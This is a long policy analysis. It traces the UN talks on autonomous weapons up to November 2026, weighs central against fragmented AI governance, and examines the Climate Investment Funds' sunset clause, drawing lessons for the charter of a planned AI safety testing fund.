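### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first agreed to discuss them in 2013. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

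At the review conference of December 2021, most parties wanted binding rules, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty. The conference told the experts only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), from the Russian news site newstes.ru, reported that a campaigner from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, expected New Zealand or Austria to start talks outside the UN. Neither country did so. The following March, Russia refused to accept the agenda, which used up two of the five meeting days.

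Supporters of a treaty stayed in the negotiation and opened a second track in the UN General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they show how many support a proposal. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons at the start of November 2023. Later that month the convention's parties gave the expert group until 2026 to work out "elements of an instrument", but not to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* criticised this result. In May 2025 the Assembly held its own consultations in New York. That year's annual meeting of the convention's parties lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, and did little more than schedule the next sessions.

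Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. During one week of talks in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. By September it was 76. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) pointed out that 70 of these states were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. The experts' final report said the law requires human control and judgement, but Russia and the United States had references to predictability and traceability taken out.

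In October seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures and no firm deadline. On 29 October the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

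#### The agreement of 21 November 2026

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how its wording was weakened. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

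The experts now have two years to develop the instrument by consensus. They can also recommend its legal force, and a binding protocol remains possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief welcomed the agreement as a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

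#### Whether the threat of leaving helped

If the threat worked, the states that oppose binding rules must have given something up to keep the subject in Geneva. The experts' mandate did become stronger, going from "possible measures" in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. The second mandate came about two weeks after the first vote in the Assembly's committee, and the third about three weeks after the vote of 163 to 5. Belgium had also warned in October that failure would weaken confidence in the convention.

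This evidence rests mostly on timing, and other things were changing as well. Armies had started using such weapons, the experts had produced a text, and many more states had said they would negotiate on it. In Løvold's account of the last night, the concessions came from the majority, and nothing suggests that Russia or the United States was worried about an outside treaty. They had little reason to worry, because campaigners were already threatening to leave when Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020, and no state had acted on the threat. Both countries had also stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions bans and carried on without them.

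Another explanation fits at least as well. Russia and the United States could have blocked any new mandate, but they accepted one that lasts two years and leaves each of them a veto. This gave the majority a reason to stay until 2028 and required the two countries to give up very little. If this explanation is right, the threat of leaving did have an effect, but it led mainly to more talks.

Human Rights Watch was partly wrong in 2022 when it said the forum could not produce a credible outcome. The parties have since agreed to write an instrument, and by September 2026 the organisation was urging them to start negotiations there. It also predicted that the forum would produce at most a voluntary commitment, and that could still prove true.

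#### What the majority can do now

Article 8 of the convention offers a partial solution. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 parties, fewer than the 70 that supported negotiations in September. Some of those 70 might not support a conference that the major military powers oppose. States adopted the convention by consensus, and Article 8 says that the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner. The opponents would surely insist on that, so a majority could start negotiations but might not be able to finish them.

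The tests conflict here. The harm is urgent and a veto has blocked the forum for years, which are both reasons to leave. An outside process could be open to every state, so exclusion is not a serious objection. But major makers of these weapons are among the countries that would stay away. Without them, a treaty would do less than the landmine ban did, because most of the states that joined would be giving up weapons they do not have.

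The best course is probably to stay in the expert group until 2028 while preparing an outside process. Supporters could draft a full treaty text in meetings open to all states, name a host government, and announce that they will adopt the text elsewhere if the expert group does not produce a binding one by then. Most of this is reversible, since the text could still become a protocol. Having a date and a host would also make the threat to leave more believable than it has been so far.

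### One body or many for AI

States face a similar choice in AI governance as a whole, although there is no general treaty to leave. They can either build one central institution or let many share the work.

Cihon and colleagues give a conditional answer. A central body would have more power. The WTO, for example, is so strong that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body would also be cheaper to take part in and could prevent contradictions between institutions, such as when the treaty protecting the ozone layer spent years encouraging replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases.

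But large bodies are slow to set up. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26 per cent in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree cuts of 38 per cent in the round that began in 1986. If companies capture a central body or its rules become outdated, everything that depends on it suffers. It also usually has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that good design matters more than the number of institutions, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

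Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubt that states will get to choose. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that AI raises too many different problems for a single institution to handle. They expect a regime complex, with separate bodies for jobs such as scientific assessment, standards and security.

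Others see having many institutions as an advantage. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues call consolidation "premature". They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and keeps working when one part fails. They argue that overlapping institutions serve as natural experiments, and that different coalitions can deal with different problems at their own speed. They admit that the internet's openness also helped spread harmful information, and that engineers had to add security later.

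The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and treats global governance as a goal the world has already abandoned. It predicts that practical rules will emerge where hospitals, banks and city governments use AI, and advises companies to learn to work with incompatible laws. That advice may be sound for a bank, but it is much less help with a model that is dangerous before anyone deploys it.

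Supporters of a universal UN forum argue that many countries will have to live with AI rules they had no part in writing. The UN's trade and development body counts 118 countries as absent from AI governance discussions, a figure cited in the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. A forum that includes every state, such as the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, gives these countries a place in the discussion. Chatham House objects that the UN's consensus process tends to weaken agreements until every state will accept them, and suspects that serious cooperation on AI may come only after a crisis.

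#### Speed and inclusion

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that several institutions will exist for years. They disagree mainly about speed, inclusion and whether separate forums will eventually converge.

The weapons cases support the claim that small groups can move faster. The landmine ban took just over a year to negotiate, while the autonomous weapons talks have lasted thirteen years. But the speed came from a shared aim, a deadline and voting, and a universal forum can at least set a deadline and vote. In 2017 the General Assembly's process produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons after only a few weeks of negotiation, but no nuclear-armed state joined it.

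A universal forum can therefore be quick if it votes, but if it needs consensus, a few members can decide the outcome even though everyone is included. In Geneva, Russia's objection to a word prevailed over 163 states' support for negotiations. Advocates of a UN forum for AI should say how it would make decisions. Kerry and colleagues, who want poorer countries to have better access to standards bodies, should also explain how to achieve this, because a network with many centres makes that access expensive.

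On military AI, Kerry and colleagues say broad consensus is impossible unless the United States and China agree first. They are probably right about consensus, but the landmine ban achieved a good deal without either country joining.

#### The Cambridge evidence on convergence

If separate forums tend to converge, a government can start a parallel institution and expect it to fit with the others later. The largest body of evidence for convergence comes from a University of Cambridge project that analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports that the project found convergence where Turobov and his colleagues had expected fragmentation.

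According to the MacArthur Foundation, which supported the project, the first half covered 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For the second half, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) added 327 documents, dated 2015 to 2024, from the African Union, the G20 group of major economies, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN and the Pacific Rim forum APEC. The researchers used a language model to help code the documents by theme, then checked quotations by hand, developed the themes and mapped the connections between them.

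All four bodies in the second half prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate, but their methods differed. On transparency, for example, APEC emphasises having human officials authorise decisions, while ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects them. Turobov and colleagues call such arrangements functionally equivalent, meaning that different rules achieve the same result. Turobov argues that such convergence is more durable than a negotiated agreement because it comes from shared problems and does not depend on diplomatic relations.

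The study shows that these bodies talk about similar subjects, but it is weaker evidence that they are converging in a way that would help a treaty. Some of the ten themes, such as "digital transformation" and "AI strategy and policy", are so broad that almost any official document on AI would fit them. The documents, which include press releases, record what the bodies said they wanted. They don't measure whether a person in an ASEAN country can challenge an AI decision as effectively as one in an APEC country. The bodies are also not independent of one another. The United States belongs to most of them, and Turobov notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles. The study's second half stops in 2024, before much of the recent institution-building.

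The talks on autonomous weapons show that states can agree on aims and still be far from agreeing on rules. In September 2026, states in Geneva accepted a common text on the need for human control, but in November they still could not agree whether the result should be binding. A study of themes in policy documents would have counted these states as converging.

Trade is a better example of convergence, since many regional and bilateral arrangements eventually came together around the WTO. But that took decades, as Cihon and colleagues point out, and states shopped for forums for much of that time. For AI, they suggest watching whether institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions take steps to work together, and whether any of them fills the gaps.

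The dozen governments should not rely on convergence. Their testing fund meets the criteria for a temporary body beside wider talks, provided companies give it access to their models. Testing is useful even if only some states pay for it, and no treaty forum yet exists for it to disrupt. A permanent organisation that set binding limits on frontier AI would be much harder to justify without the United States and China, and harder to undo if those two countries later agreed to something else.

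## The Climate Investment Funds and the sunset clause that was never used

Donors set up the Climate Investment Funds (CIF) at the World Bank in 2008 as a temporary measure, and promised in the founding documents to close them once the UN climate talks had produced their own financial system. The talks did produce a fund, but the CIF are still open, and one of them now borrows from investors by issuing bonds.

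### Two funds beside the UN climate talks

In December 2007, the parties to the UN climate convention agreed in Bali to negotiate the future of the climate regime, including how to pay for it. The Climate Investment Funds (CIF) were set up before those talks had made much progress. Development banks, donors and developing countries agreed on the design in Potsdam in May 2008, and the World Bank's directors approved it on 1 July, according to the CIF's *Governance Framework for the Strategic Climate Fund* (2011). Fourteen countries initially contributed about $8 billion, according to the UK government's *Climate Investment Funds Annual Review 2025* (2026).

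The money goes through two funds. The Clean Technology Fund mainly helps middle-income countries build large-scale low-carbon projects. The Strategic Climate Fund mainly serves poorer countries, with separate programmes for forests, renewable energy and adapting to climate change. Both pay the World Bank and regional development banks, which combine the money with their own loans and run the projects.

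Donors did not want to wait for the talks. They described the CIF as an "interim measure" to fill immediate gaps in finance. The development banks already had the staff, clients and procedures to spend large sums, and donors hoped to learn what worked before a permanent system existed. Donors may also have wanted control. The UK government, which helped design the CIF, still lists its "meaningful influence over decisions" among the reasons to keep contributing.

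Developing countries objected to keeping the money at the World Bank, where votes depend largely on a country's shares. They wanted climate finance under the authority of the convention's parties, where each country has an equal say. They also saw the money as something rich countries owed under the convention. Lending it through a bank made it look like ordinary aid and put countries that had done little to cause climate change into debt for dealing with it. During the 2008 talks, the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, proposed that money pledged outside the convention should not count towards rich countries' commitments under it.

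The founders made several concessions to these concerns. The Strategic Climate Fund's committee has eight voting members from contributor countries and eight from recipient countries, so recipients have far more say than they do at the Bank. Paragraph 34 of the framework bars the Partnership Forum, a large meeting of everyone involved in the CIF, from producing agreed texts or declarations that anyone could use as a basis for discussion in the UN talks. This rule is easy to check and blocks one specific way of prejudicing a negotiation. The sunset clause had a broader purpose and much looser wording.

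### Paragraphs 56 to 58

Paragraph 56 recognises that the Strategic Climate Fund "is not to prejudice" the UN talks on the climate regime, including its "financial architecture". It then goes further than a without-prejudice clause has to, stating that the fund will take the steps needed to conclude its operations "once a new financial architecture is effective".

The next sentence requires the World Bank, as trustee, to stop signing contribution agreements once "the agreement providing for the new financial architecture is effective". This event comes before the one that triggers the fund's closure, since an agreement can take effect years before the institutions it creates are working. The drafters seem to have planned for new money to stop first and for the fund to close later. The committee would choose when to stop allocating the remaining money.

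Under paragraph 57, the trustee keeps collecting repayments on loans still outstanding until a date set in each contributor's agreement. It then tries to pass that contributor's share to another fund with a similar objective, or returns it to the contributor.

Paragraph 58 makes an exception that lets the committee keep the fund going, with changes, if the outcome of the UN negotiations "so indicates" and the trustee consents. The paragraph does not specify what would count as an indication or who would decide whether negotiators had given one.

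As written, the sunset clause made closure the default, and the fund needed a signal from the UN talks to continue. In practice, the fund would stay open until somebody decided that the event that triggered the clause had occurred.

### An undefined trigger

The CIF secretariat admitted in *Future Directions of the Strategic Climate Fund* (2019) that neither "financial architecture" nor "effective" was defined in the UN climate talks or in the fund's other documents. The committee would therefore have to decide when the architecture was effective. The secretariat thought the committee should also decide when the trustee had to stop accepting new money, although paragraph 56 gives the duty to stop to the trustee and doesn't mention the committee.

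There are several possible dates in the history of the UN's own fund, the Green Climate Fund. States decided to create it in December 2010, according to Climate Funds Update's *Green Climate Fund*. In May 2015 it reached financial "effectiveness", meaning contributors had turned more than half of their first pledges into firm commitments. Its board approved the first projects that November. The Paris Agreement, which uses the convention's existing financial mechanism, entered into force a year later.

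A lawyer could defend any of these dates. May 2015 fits the wording best, because the milestone the UN fund reached then had the same name as the clause's condition, but a fund with money and no projects is hardly a working system. A lawyer could also argue that "architecture" means the whole set of climate funds, banks and rules, which will never be finished, so the clause would never apply.

The voting rule made the missing definitions more important. The committee decides by consensus, and under paragraph 22 a proposal that cannot reach consensus is postponed or withdrawn. Any one of the sixteen voting members could therefore block a finding that the architecture was effective, and if the members could not agree, the fund would stay open. All sixteen represented countries that either paid into the fund or could receive money from it. The climate convention's representatives could attend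 only as observers.

### The decisions of 2016 and 2019

The first postponement is easy to defend. In June 2016 the committees of the two funds put off the decision but set a new date for it, June 2019. Devex's *The world's largest international climate funds* (2016) reported that at about that time the Green Climate Fund had approved 17 projects but had not yet paid out any money. Halfway through the year, it had also reached only about a tenth of its target for new approvals. The Clean Technology Fund had already disbursed $1.58 billion. Closing the CIF then would have ended a working source of finance in favour of one that had yet to pay for anything.

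Meanwhile, the Strategic Climate Fund invited 25 more countries to join in 2014 and 2015, just as the Green Climate Fund was getting started. These countries drew up investment plans with the development banks, but no large new contributions arrived to pay for them. By 2019 the unfunded projects came to almost $1.9 billion, of which $1.6 billion was for adapting to climate change. Countries and banks had to look elsewhere for money, especially to the Green Climate Fund.

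The fate of the unfunded projects is the best evidence on whether the Green Climate Fund could have replaced the Strategic Climate Fund. Staff from both funds and the banks jointly assessed these projects. The Strategic Climate Fund had paid to develop projects from an early stage and promised a sum in advance, whereas the Green Climate Fund expected advanced proposals with the banks' own money already guaranteed. Some projects were also too small to justify the cost of applying. Only the World Bank sought money from the Green Climate Fund, for five projects worth $155 million, or about 8 per cent of the total.

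The intended successor could not easily take over the CIF's work, which is a legitimate argument for keeping the CIF. But the Strategic Climate Fund had grown shortly before it was due to consider closing, and the projects it could not pay for became part of the case for continuing. Any fund can create this argument for itself by approving new plans near its planned end.

In January 2019 most committee members said that triggering the clause in June would be premature. They cited the CIF's track record, the urgency of climate action and the continued need for effective ways to deliver money. Only the last reason has much to do with paragraph 56, which depends on whether a new system is working. The other two would justify keeping any good climate fund open as long as the climate is in danger.

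The secretariat then told the Strategic Climate Fund's committee that it could trigger the clause, postpone the decision or recommend removing the clause. The secretariat reprinted paragraph 58, the only provision written for keeping the fund open, but did not propose using it. To use it, the committee would have had to point to something in the outcome of the UN talks. Removing the clause would have required agreement from dozens of governments. None of the three paragraphs provided for postponing the decision, but the committee could do so as long as no member blocked it.

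In June 2019 the committees indefinitely postponed the decision on how to implement the sunset clause. France and Sweden abstained, and the CIF planned to raise new money as early as January 2020, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Climate Investment Funds quietly postpone decision on how to implement 'sunset clause'* (2019). At the same meeting, the committees asked for proposals for four new programmes, according to the Climate Investment Funds' *Options for Governance Structure of New CIF Programs*.

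France or Sweden could have blocked the postponement, but the funds would still have continued, because a blocked proposal is postponed or withdrawn. At most, a block would have kept the subject on the agenda.

The 2019 decision is harder to justify than the one in 2016. By 2019 the Green Climate Fund had been approving projects for more than three years and was about to raise its second round of funding. If the committee members thought it still wasn't ready, they could have set another date, as they had done before.

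### The Clean Technology Fund's new text

In December 2024 the Clean Technology Fund adopted new rules, set out in the Climate Investment Funds' *Governance Framework for the Clean Technology Fund* (2024). The section headed "Sunset clause" remains, but it now provides only that the committee "may decide to conclude the operations" of the fund. It has no trigger and does not mention the UN talks. A footnote records the indefinite postponement made in 2019.

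The new text gives the committee almost no power it lacked before. In 2019 the secretariat assured the Strategic Climate Fund's committee that it could stop new contributions at any time, even if it removed the sunset clause. The original clause was valuable because it created an expectation that the fund would close, so anyone who wanted to keep it open had to explain why. The new text shifts that burden to those who want to close it.

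The new rules do add a review every five years, in which the committee must consider, among other things, whether the fund complements other climate funds and brings in additional money. This gives critics a scheduled time to raise these questions. The findings may also inform contributors' decisions about giving more. But the only responses listed in the rules are steps to "support and/or enhance" the fund, and no rule links a bad review to closure.

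The protection a clause offers also depends on how easy it is to amend. Under the Strategic Climate Fund's paragraph 59, every current contributor, every recipient country with allocated funding, and the trustee must agree to any amendment.

The Clean Technology Fund's secretariat now sends an amendment to the same three groups, and the amendment passes if nobody objects within six weeks. If somebody objects, the parties have two more weeks to resolve the matter, after which the amendment "will be considered approved". Read literally, this rule lets an objection delay an amendment by two weeks but not stop it. The drafters may have meant that the amendment passes only if the objection has been resolved.

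The committee still has to recommend an amendment first, which gives its sixteen voting members some protection that other countries lack. That protection weakened in December 2025, when, according to the UK government, the committees agreed that a decision can pass by a double majority if every attempt at consensus fails. A single country can no longer be sure of blocking a change. If the new rule also covers closure, a single country can no longer keep the funds open against everyone else either.

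### How borrowing makes closure harder

The new text accompanied a new way of raising money, a bond programme that the committee approved in July 2024. The Climate Investment Funds' *CIF Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how a company set up to issue the bonds listed in London that November. The company sold the first bond in January 2025. The committee cited the bond programme, a parallel fund and a new hosting agreement with the World Bank as reasons for the new rules. It gave no reason for changing the sunset clause, but the timing suggests that the change was meant to reassure investors, who would have had good cause to worry about a clause that could close the fund after an undefined event.

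The fund has lent large sums through the development banks, and borrowers are gradually repaying them. The company sells bonds and gives the proceeds to the fund, which spends them on new projects. The fund later gives the company money to pay bondholders, largely from repayments of its older loans.

Suppose a fund expects $3 billion in repayments and has no debt. If it closes, it stops lending, collects the $3 billion and distributes it on its contributors' behalf. Now suppose that before closing, it borrows $2 billion at market rates and lends it out at lower rates. It must pay back the $2 billion with interest on fixed dates, however slowly the new loans are repaid. The contributors have to wait, and they bear the first losses if some borrowers default.

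The fund could still close by ending bond sales and project approvals, then paying off its debts as they fall due. The first bond raised $500 million, a small sum compared with the more than $9 billion that contributors have paid in. But the UK government reports an estimate that the bond programme could raise between $5 billion and $7.5 billion over ten years. Each new bond may push back the date by which the fund could finish closing.

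Bondholders also gain an interest in how the fund is run. Holders of Kyoto Protocol carbon credits had a similar interest in keeping a flawed scheme going, but bondholders have a contract as well. British officials have a related concern that dealing with financial markets could make the CIF too cautious about what they fund. In 2019 the secretariat had listed the CIF's willingness to take risks among the reasons to keep them.

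Since 2020, governments' loan contributions have gone into the parallel fund, which does not support the bonds and which the committee can close separately.

### The Strategic Climate Fund's clause today

The Strategic Climate Fund does not appear to have made the same change. Its most recent published framework seems to be the one amended in December 2011, which still contains paragraphs 56 to 58. The World Bank (2025) quoted the framework in a trustee's report, but only from a paragraph on financial reporting, which a later amendment might have left unchanged.

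Parts of the 2011 text are out of date. It provides for a sub-committee for each programme, but the Climate Investment Funds dissolved these sub-committees in a 2024 reform. The two committees also agreed in 2023 to add a dispute-settlement procedure to both frameworks. A revision is therefore likely if it has not already happened, and it could also change the sunset clause.

For now, the two funds probably close under different conditions. The Clean Technology Fund can close if its committee decides to. The Strategic Climate Fund must still close once a new financial architecture is effective, but its committee has put off deciding whether that has happened, and a member could ask for a decision at any time.

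### Rivalry or working finance

Critics saw the 2019 decision as a threat to the UN's Green Climate Fund. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, quoted Liane Schalatek, an elected civil society observer at the Green Climate Fund. She argued that the international community had clearly chosen the Green Climate Fund as its main climate fund. The CIF would now be asking the same governments for money just as the Green Climate Fund was trying to raise more, and she thought anything they gave to the CIF was unlikely to increase their total climate funding.

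Many recipient countries disagreed. In April 2019, 45 of them signed a statement asking donors to give the CIF adequate resources. The secretariat described the signatories as ministers, though some were deputies or officials and one was listed only as "Government of India". In April 2016, the G24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions at the IMF and World Bank, had called for an urgent replenishment of the CIF.

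This support was broad. Well over half of the 72 countries with CIF projects at the time signed the statement. At least fifteen signatures came from environment ministers or officials, so the statement didn't come only from finance ministries used to dealing with the Bank. Nor did it come mainly from countries waiting for money. Of the 18 countries with unfunded projects in the Strategic Climate Fund, 12 signed, only a slightly higher share than among all recipients.

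A government could also want the CIF to continue while wanting a strong UN fund. The statement asked for a system that used the strengths of each climate fund, including the Green Climate Fund. A government can think the CIF should not have been set up at the World Bank and still want to keep a source of finance that works.

But the signatories all had something to gain from the CIF. If the CIF took money from the Green Climate Fund, to which roughly 150 developing countries can apply, countries without CIF projects would bear much of the loss. Those countries had not signed, and many had no direct seat on the committees. The CIF also choose which countries to invite, and many that want the money do not get it. A recent renewable energy programme received 54 expressions of interest and invited 10 countries to prepare plans, according to the UK government.

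The British review offers some evidence that the CIF work well. By the end of 2023 they had disbursed 66 per cent of the money approved since 2015, against 30 per cent at the Green Climate Fund. Each dollar from the CIF comes with about ten dollars from other sources, compared with three at the Green Climate Fund. These comparisons favour the CIF for reasons other than good management. The CIF had a seven-year head start and put much of their money into large energy projects in middle-income countries, where other lenders are easier to find. Britain is also not a neutral judge, because it helped design the CIF and has provided 29 per cent of all contributions.

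The recipients' support and the Green Climate Fund's slow payments were good reasons to keep the CIF open in 2019, but not to leave the decision on closing it without a date. The CIF had promised to make way for whatever the UN talks produced. The committees could have kept that promise in force by asking the climate convention's parties whether they still wanted the funds, a step that paragraph 58 seems to invite.

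Since then, the dispute has cooled. The CIF, the Green Climate Fund and two other climate funds have a plan for working together. The Bank Information Center, an American organisation that monitors development banks, was an observer at the Strategic Climate Fund from 2021 to 2024. Its *Climate Investment Funds 2.0* considers how the CIF could complement other funds, which assumes that the CIF will continue. The British review gives the start date of the UK's programme as May 2009 and its end date as "N/A".

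Contributors can still refuse to pay. A CIF programme for cities is on hold because no other donor joined Britain in supporting it, and Britain has moved its £20 million elsewhere. Withholding money can end a programme that donors dislike, but it does not help countries that object to one donors support.

### What the contributions show

Schalatek's objection assumes that much of the money given to the CIF would otherwise have gone to the Green Climate Fund. The rules do not prevent such diversion. Contributors to the Strategic Climate Fund promise that their money adds to existing aid, but they make no promise about money they might otherwise have given to a UN fund.

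The accounts of the CIF and the Green Climate Fund are hard to compare year by year. CIF contributions go into the two main funds and the parallel fund, on which the World Bank (2025) reports separately. Donors pledge to the Green Climate Fund in rounds lasting several years, and its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) gives one total for the first round. The Strategic Climate Fund's accounts follow the calendar year, while the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds Financial Snapshot, Fiscal 2024* covers the year to June. Climate Funds Update (2026) tracks totals for both the CIF and the Green Climate Fund.

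| Period | Climate Investment Funds | Green Climate Fund | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2014 | About $8 billion in initial contributions | First pledges in 2014, for use from 2015 | UK government; Climate Funds Update |
| 2015 to 2019 | $8.2 billion received in total by mid-2016 | $9.3 billion confirmed for the first round | Devex; Green Climate Fund |
| 2023 | $318 million net, Strategic Climate Fund only | Included in part in the figure below | World Bank |
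| 2024 | Minus $43 million net, Strategic Climate Fund only | $1.6 billion in the year to June | World Bank; World Bank |
| Total to the end of 2025 | $9.1 billion, Clean Technology Fund only | $23.8 billion deposited, $30 billion pledged | Climate Funds Update |

Figures for a single year can be misleading. The 2024 figure is negative because it is a net amount, and deductions that year were larger than new contributions.

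The totals put a rough limit on the damage to the Green Climate Fund. Britain's $3.6 billion is 29 per cent of all contributions to the CIF, which implies a total of about $12.4 billion. The CIF had received $8.2 billion by mid-2016, so donors have added around $4 billion since the Green Climate Fund began work. If all of that money would otherwise have gone to the Green Climate Fund, its deposits would now be nearly a fifth larger. That would be a serious loss, but the CIF clearly did not stop the Green Climate Fund from getting started. The calculation leaves out the first $8 billion, which donors gave before the Green Climate Fund could accept money.

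Changes over time are less informative. Governments have pledged an average of about $10 billion a round to the Green Climate Fund in the two rounds since 2019, only slightly more than in the first. Such slow growth could be explained by the CIF taking some of the money or by tight aid budgets.

Individual contributors are a better test, and Britain is the most useful because it is among the largest donors to the CIF. In August 2019, two months after the postponement, it announced that it would double its contribution to the Green Climate Fund, to £1.44 billion. In 2021 it pledged another £500 million to the CIF. Britain made no cut to the Green Climate Fund that would suggest it was diverting money to the CIF. But its climate spending was growing, so some of the £500 million might still have gone to the Green Climate Fund if the CIF had closed.

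Other events can easily hide any effect of the CIF. In 2025 the United States abandoned a $4 billion commitment to the Green Climate Fund, according to Devex's *Green Climate Fund hits record $3.26B in project finance for 2025* (2025). The decision reflected a change of president. The abandoned commitment was about as large as everything donors have added to the CIF since mid-2016.

In July 2026 the Green Climate Fund's board began preparing to raise money for 2028 to 2031, after developed countries had argued that more countries should contribute (Chatterjee 2026, *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*). The new pledges will allow another comparison between governments that pay into the CIF and those that do not.

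Contributions do not capture all of the possible diversion, however, because the Clean Technology Fund also receives loan repayments, which back its bonds. If the fund had closed, its contributors could have sent their shares of those repayments to another fund with a similar objective, most obviously the Green Climate Fund. The bonds themselves divert nothing, because the investors who buy them would not have given that money to the Green Climate Fund.

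## Drafting the link to the negotiation and the end date

The founders of the Climate Investment Funds promised that the funds would give way to the UN's own system, but never defined the event that would require the funds to close. The dozen governments planning a fund for AI safety testing can avoid that mistake if their charter specifies how the fund relates to any wider negotiation on AI and when the fund ends. They should draft the link to the negotiation first, because the end date may depend on it.

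### Without-prejudice clauses

A without-prejudice clause is a statement that an arrangement is not meant to affect the outcome of a negotiation. By itself it obliges nobody to do anything, but it can help in an argument. If a founder claims in treaty talks that other states have already accepted its permanent seat, those states can cite the clause and reply that the fund's seats prove nothing. The clause does not bring back money that has gone to the fund or make the founders any less comfortable without a treaty.

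Drafters can strengthen the clause by adding a prohibition. Article 6 of the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas (United Nations, 2023) bars anyone from using the agreement, or anything done under it, to support or contest a claim to sovereignty. A coastal state therefore cannot cite a new marine reserve as evidence that the water is its own. The fund's charter could likewise bar members from citing its seats, voting rules or test standards as precedents. Members could still propose the same rules in the treaty talks, but they would have to defend them on their merits.

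### The duty not to undermine other bodies

The high seas agreement also governs how its parties treat existing organisations, such as those that manage fisheries. Article 5(2) requires the parties to apply the agreement "in a manner that does not undermine" relevant legal instruments, frameworks and bodies, and to promote coordination with them.

How far this restrains anyone depends on what "undermine" means. If the parties protected an area where a regional fisheries organisation allows fishing, they would undermine the organisation on a strict reading simply by making rules in its field. On a looser reading, they would do so only if they made it less effective, and a reserve that helped fish stocks recover might make it more effective. During the negotiations, states that wanted global management of the high seas disagreed about the phrase with states that preferred to rely on regional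 bodies. The phrase stayed in the final text, probably because each side could accept it on its own reading.

It is also unclear which bodies the duty protects. *Not ‘undermining’ who?*, an article written during the talks, tried to work this out from a draft that referred only to "relevant" bodies. In a formal declaration reproduced by the legal database i-law, Chile has since said that the agreement must "in no case undermine" existing bodies and calls for a "collaborative and non-prescriptive approach". This seems to favour the strict reading. The agreement is now in force. In *Flexible interpretation and strategic interaction of the “not undermine” clause*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues expect the clause's practical effect to depend on how the parties, states that may still join and dispute settlement bodies deal with one another, so drafters who copy the phrase leave others to decide what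 it means.

Under Article 8(2), the agreement's parties must also "endeavour to promote, as appropriate" its objectives when they take part in other organisations. *BBNJ Policy Recommendations*, from the deep-ocean specialist network DOSI, describes the whole arrangement as a "dual-ended" obligation and warns that states may otherwise shop for the forum with the weakest rules. But a government can easily say that it endeavoured, or that promotion was not appropriate.

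The AI fund faces a further difficulty because the treaty body it should avoid undermining does not exist yet. The charter would work better if it prohibited particular acts. For example, it could forbid the fund from signing a contract that stops an AI company from giving a later treaty body the same access to its models. Anyone who read the contract could check whether the fund had complied.

### Observer seats and binding guidance

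A fund that grants an observer seat must admit the observer, but its members need not take the observer's advice. The seat's value depends on which meetings it covers. The board of the fund for responding to loss and damage, which is meant to help developing countries cope with harm from climate change, met in Manila in July 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* that the board did much of its work in closed sessions and that observers saw little of it. An AI fund should let observers from the treaty talks attend closed sessions, read the papers in advance and put items on the agenda.

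Binding guidance gives a treaty body more control. The loss and damage fund is accountable to the parties to the climate convention and the Paris Agreement and works under their guidance, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. It is therefore a treaty fund, and only its housing at the World Bank is provisional. Each year its board reports to the parties, who can give it guidance on policies, priorities and eligibility. The board must respond with "appropriate action" (Hong 2026, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*), but this wording lets the board judge what is appropriate.

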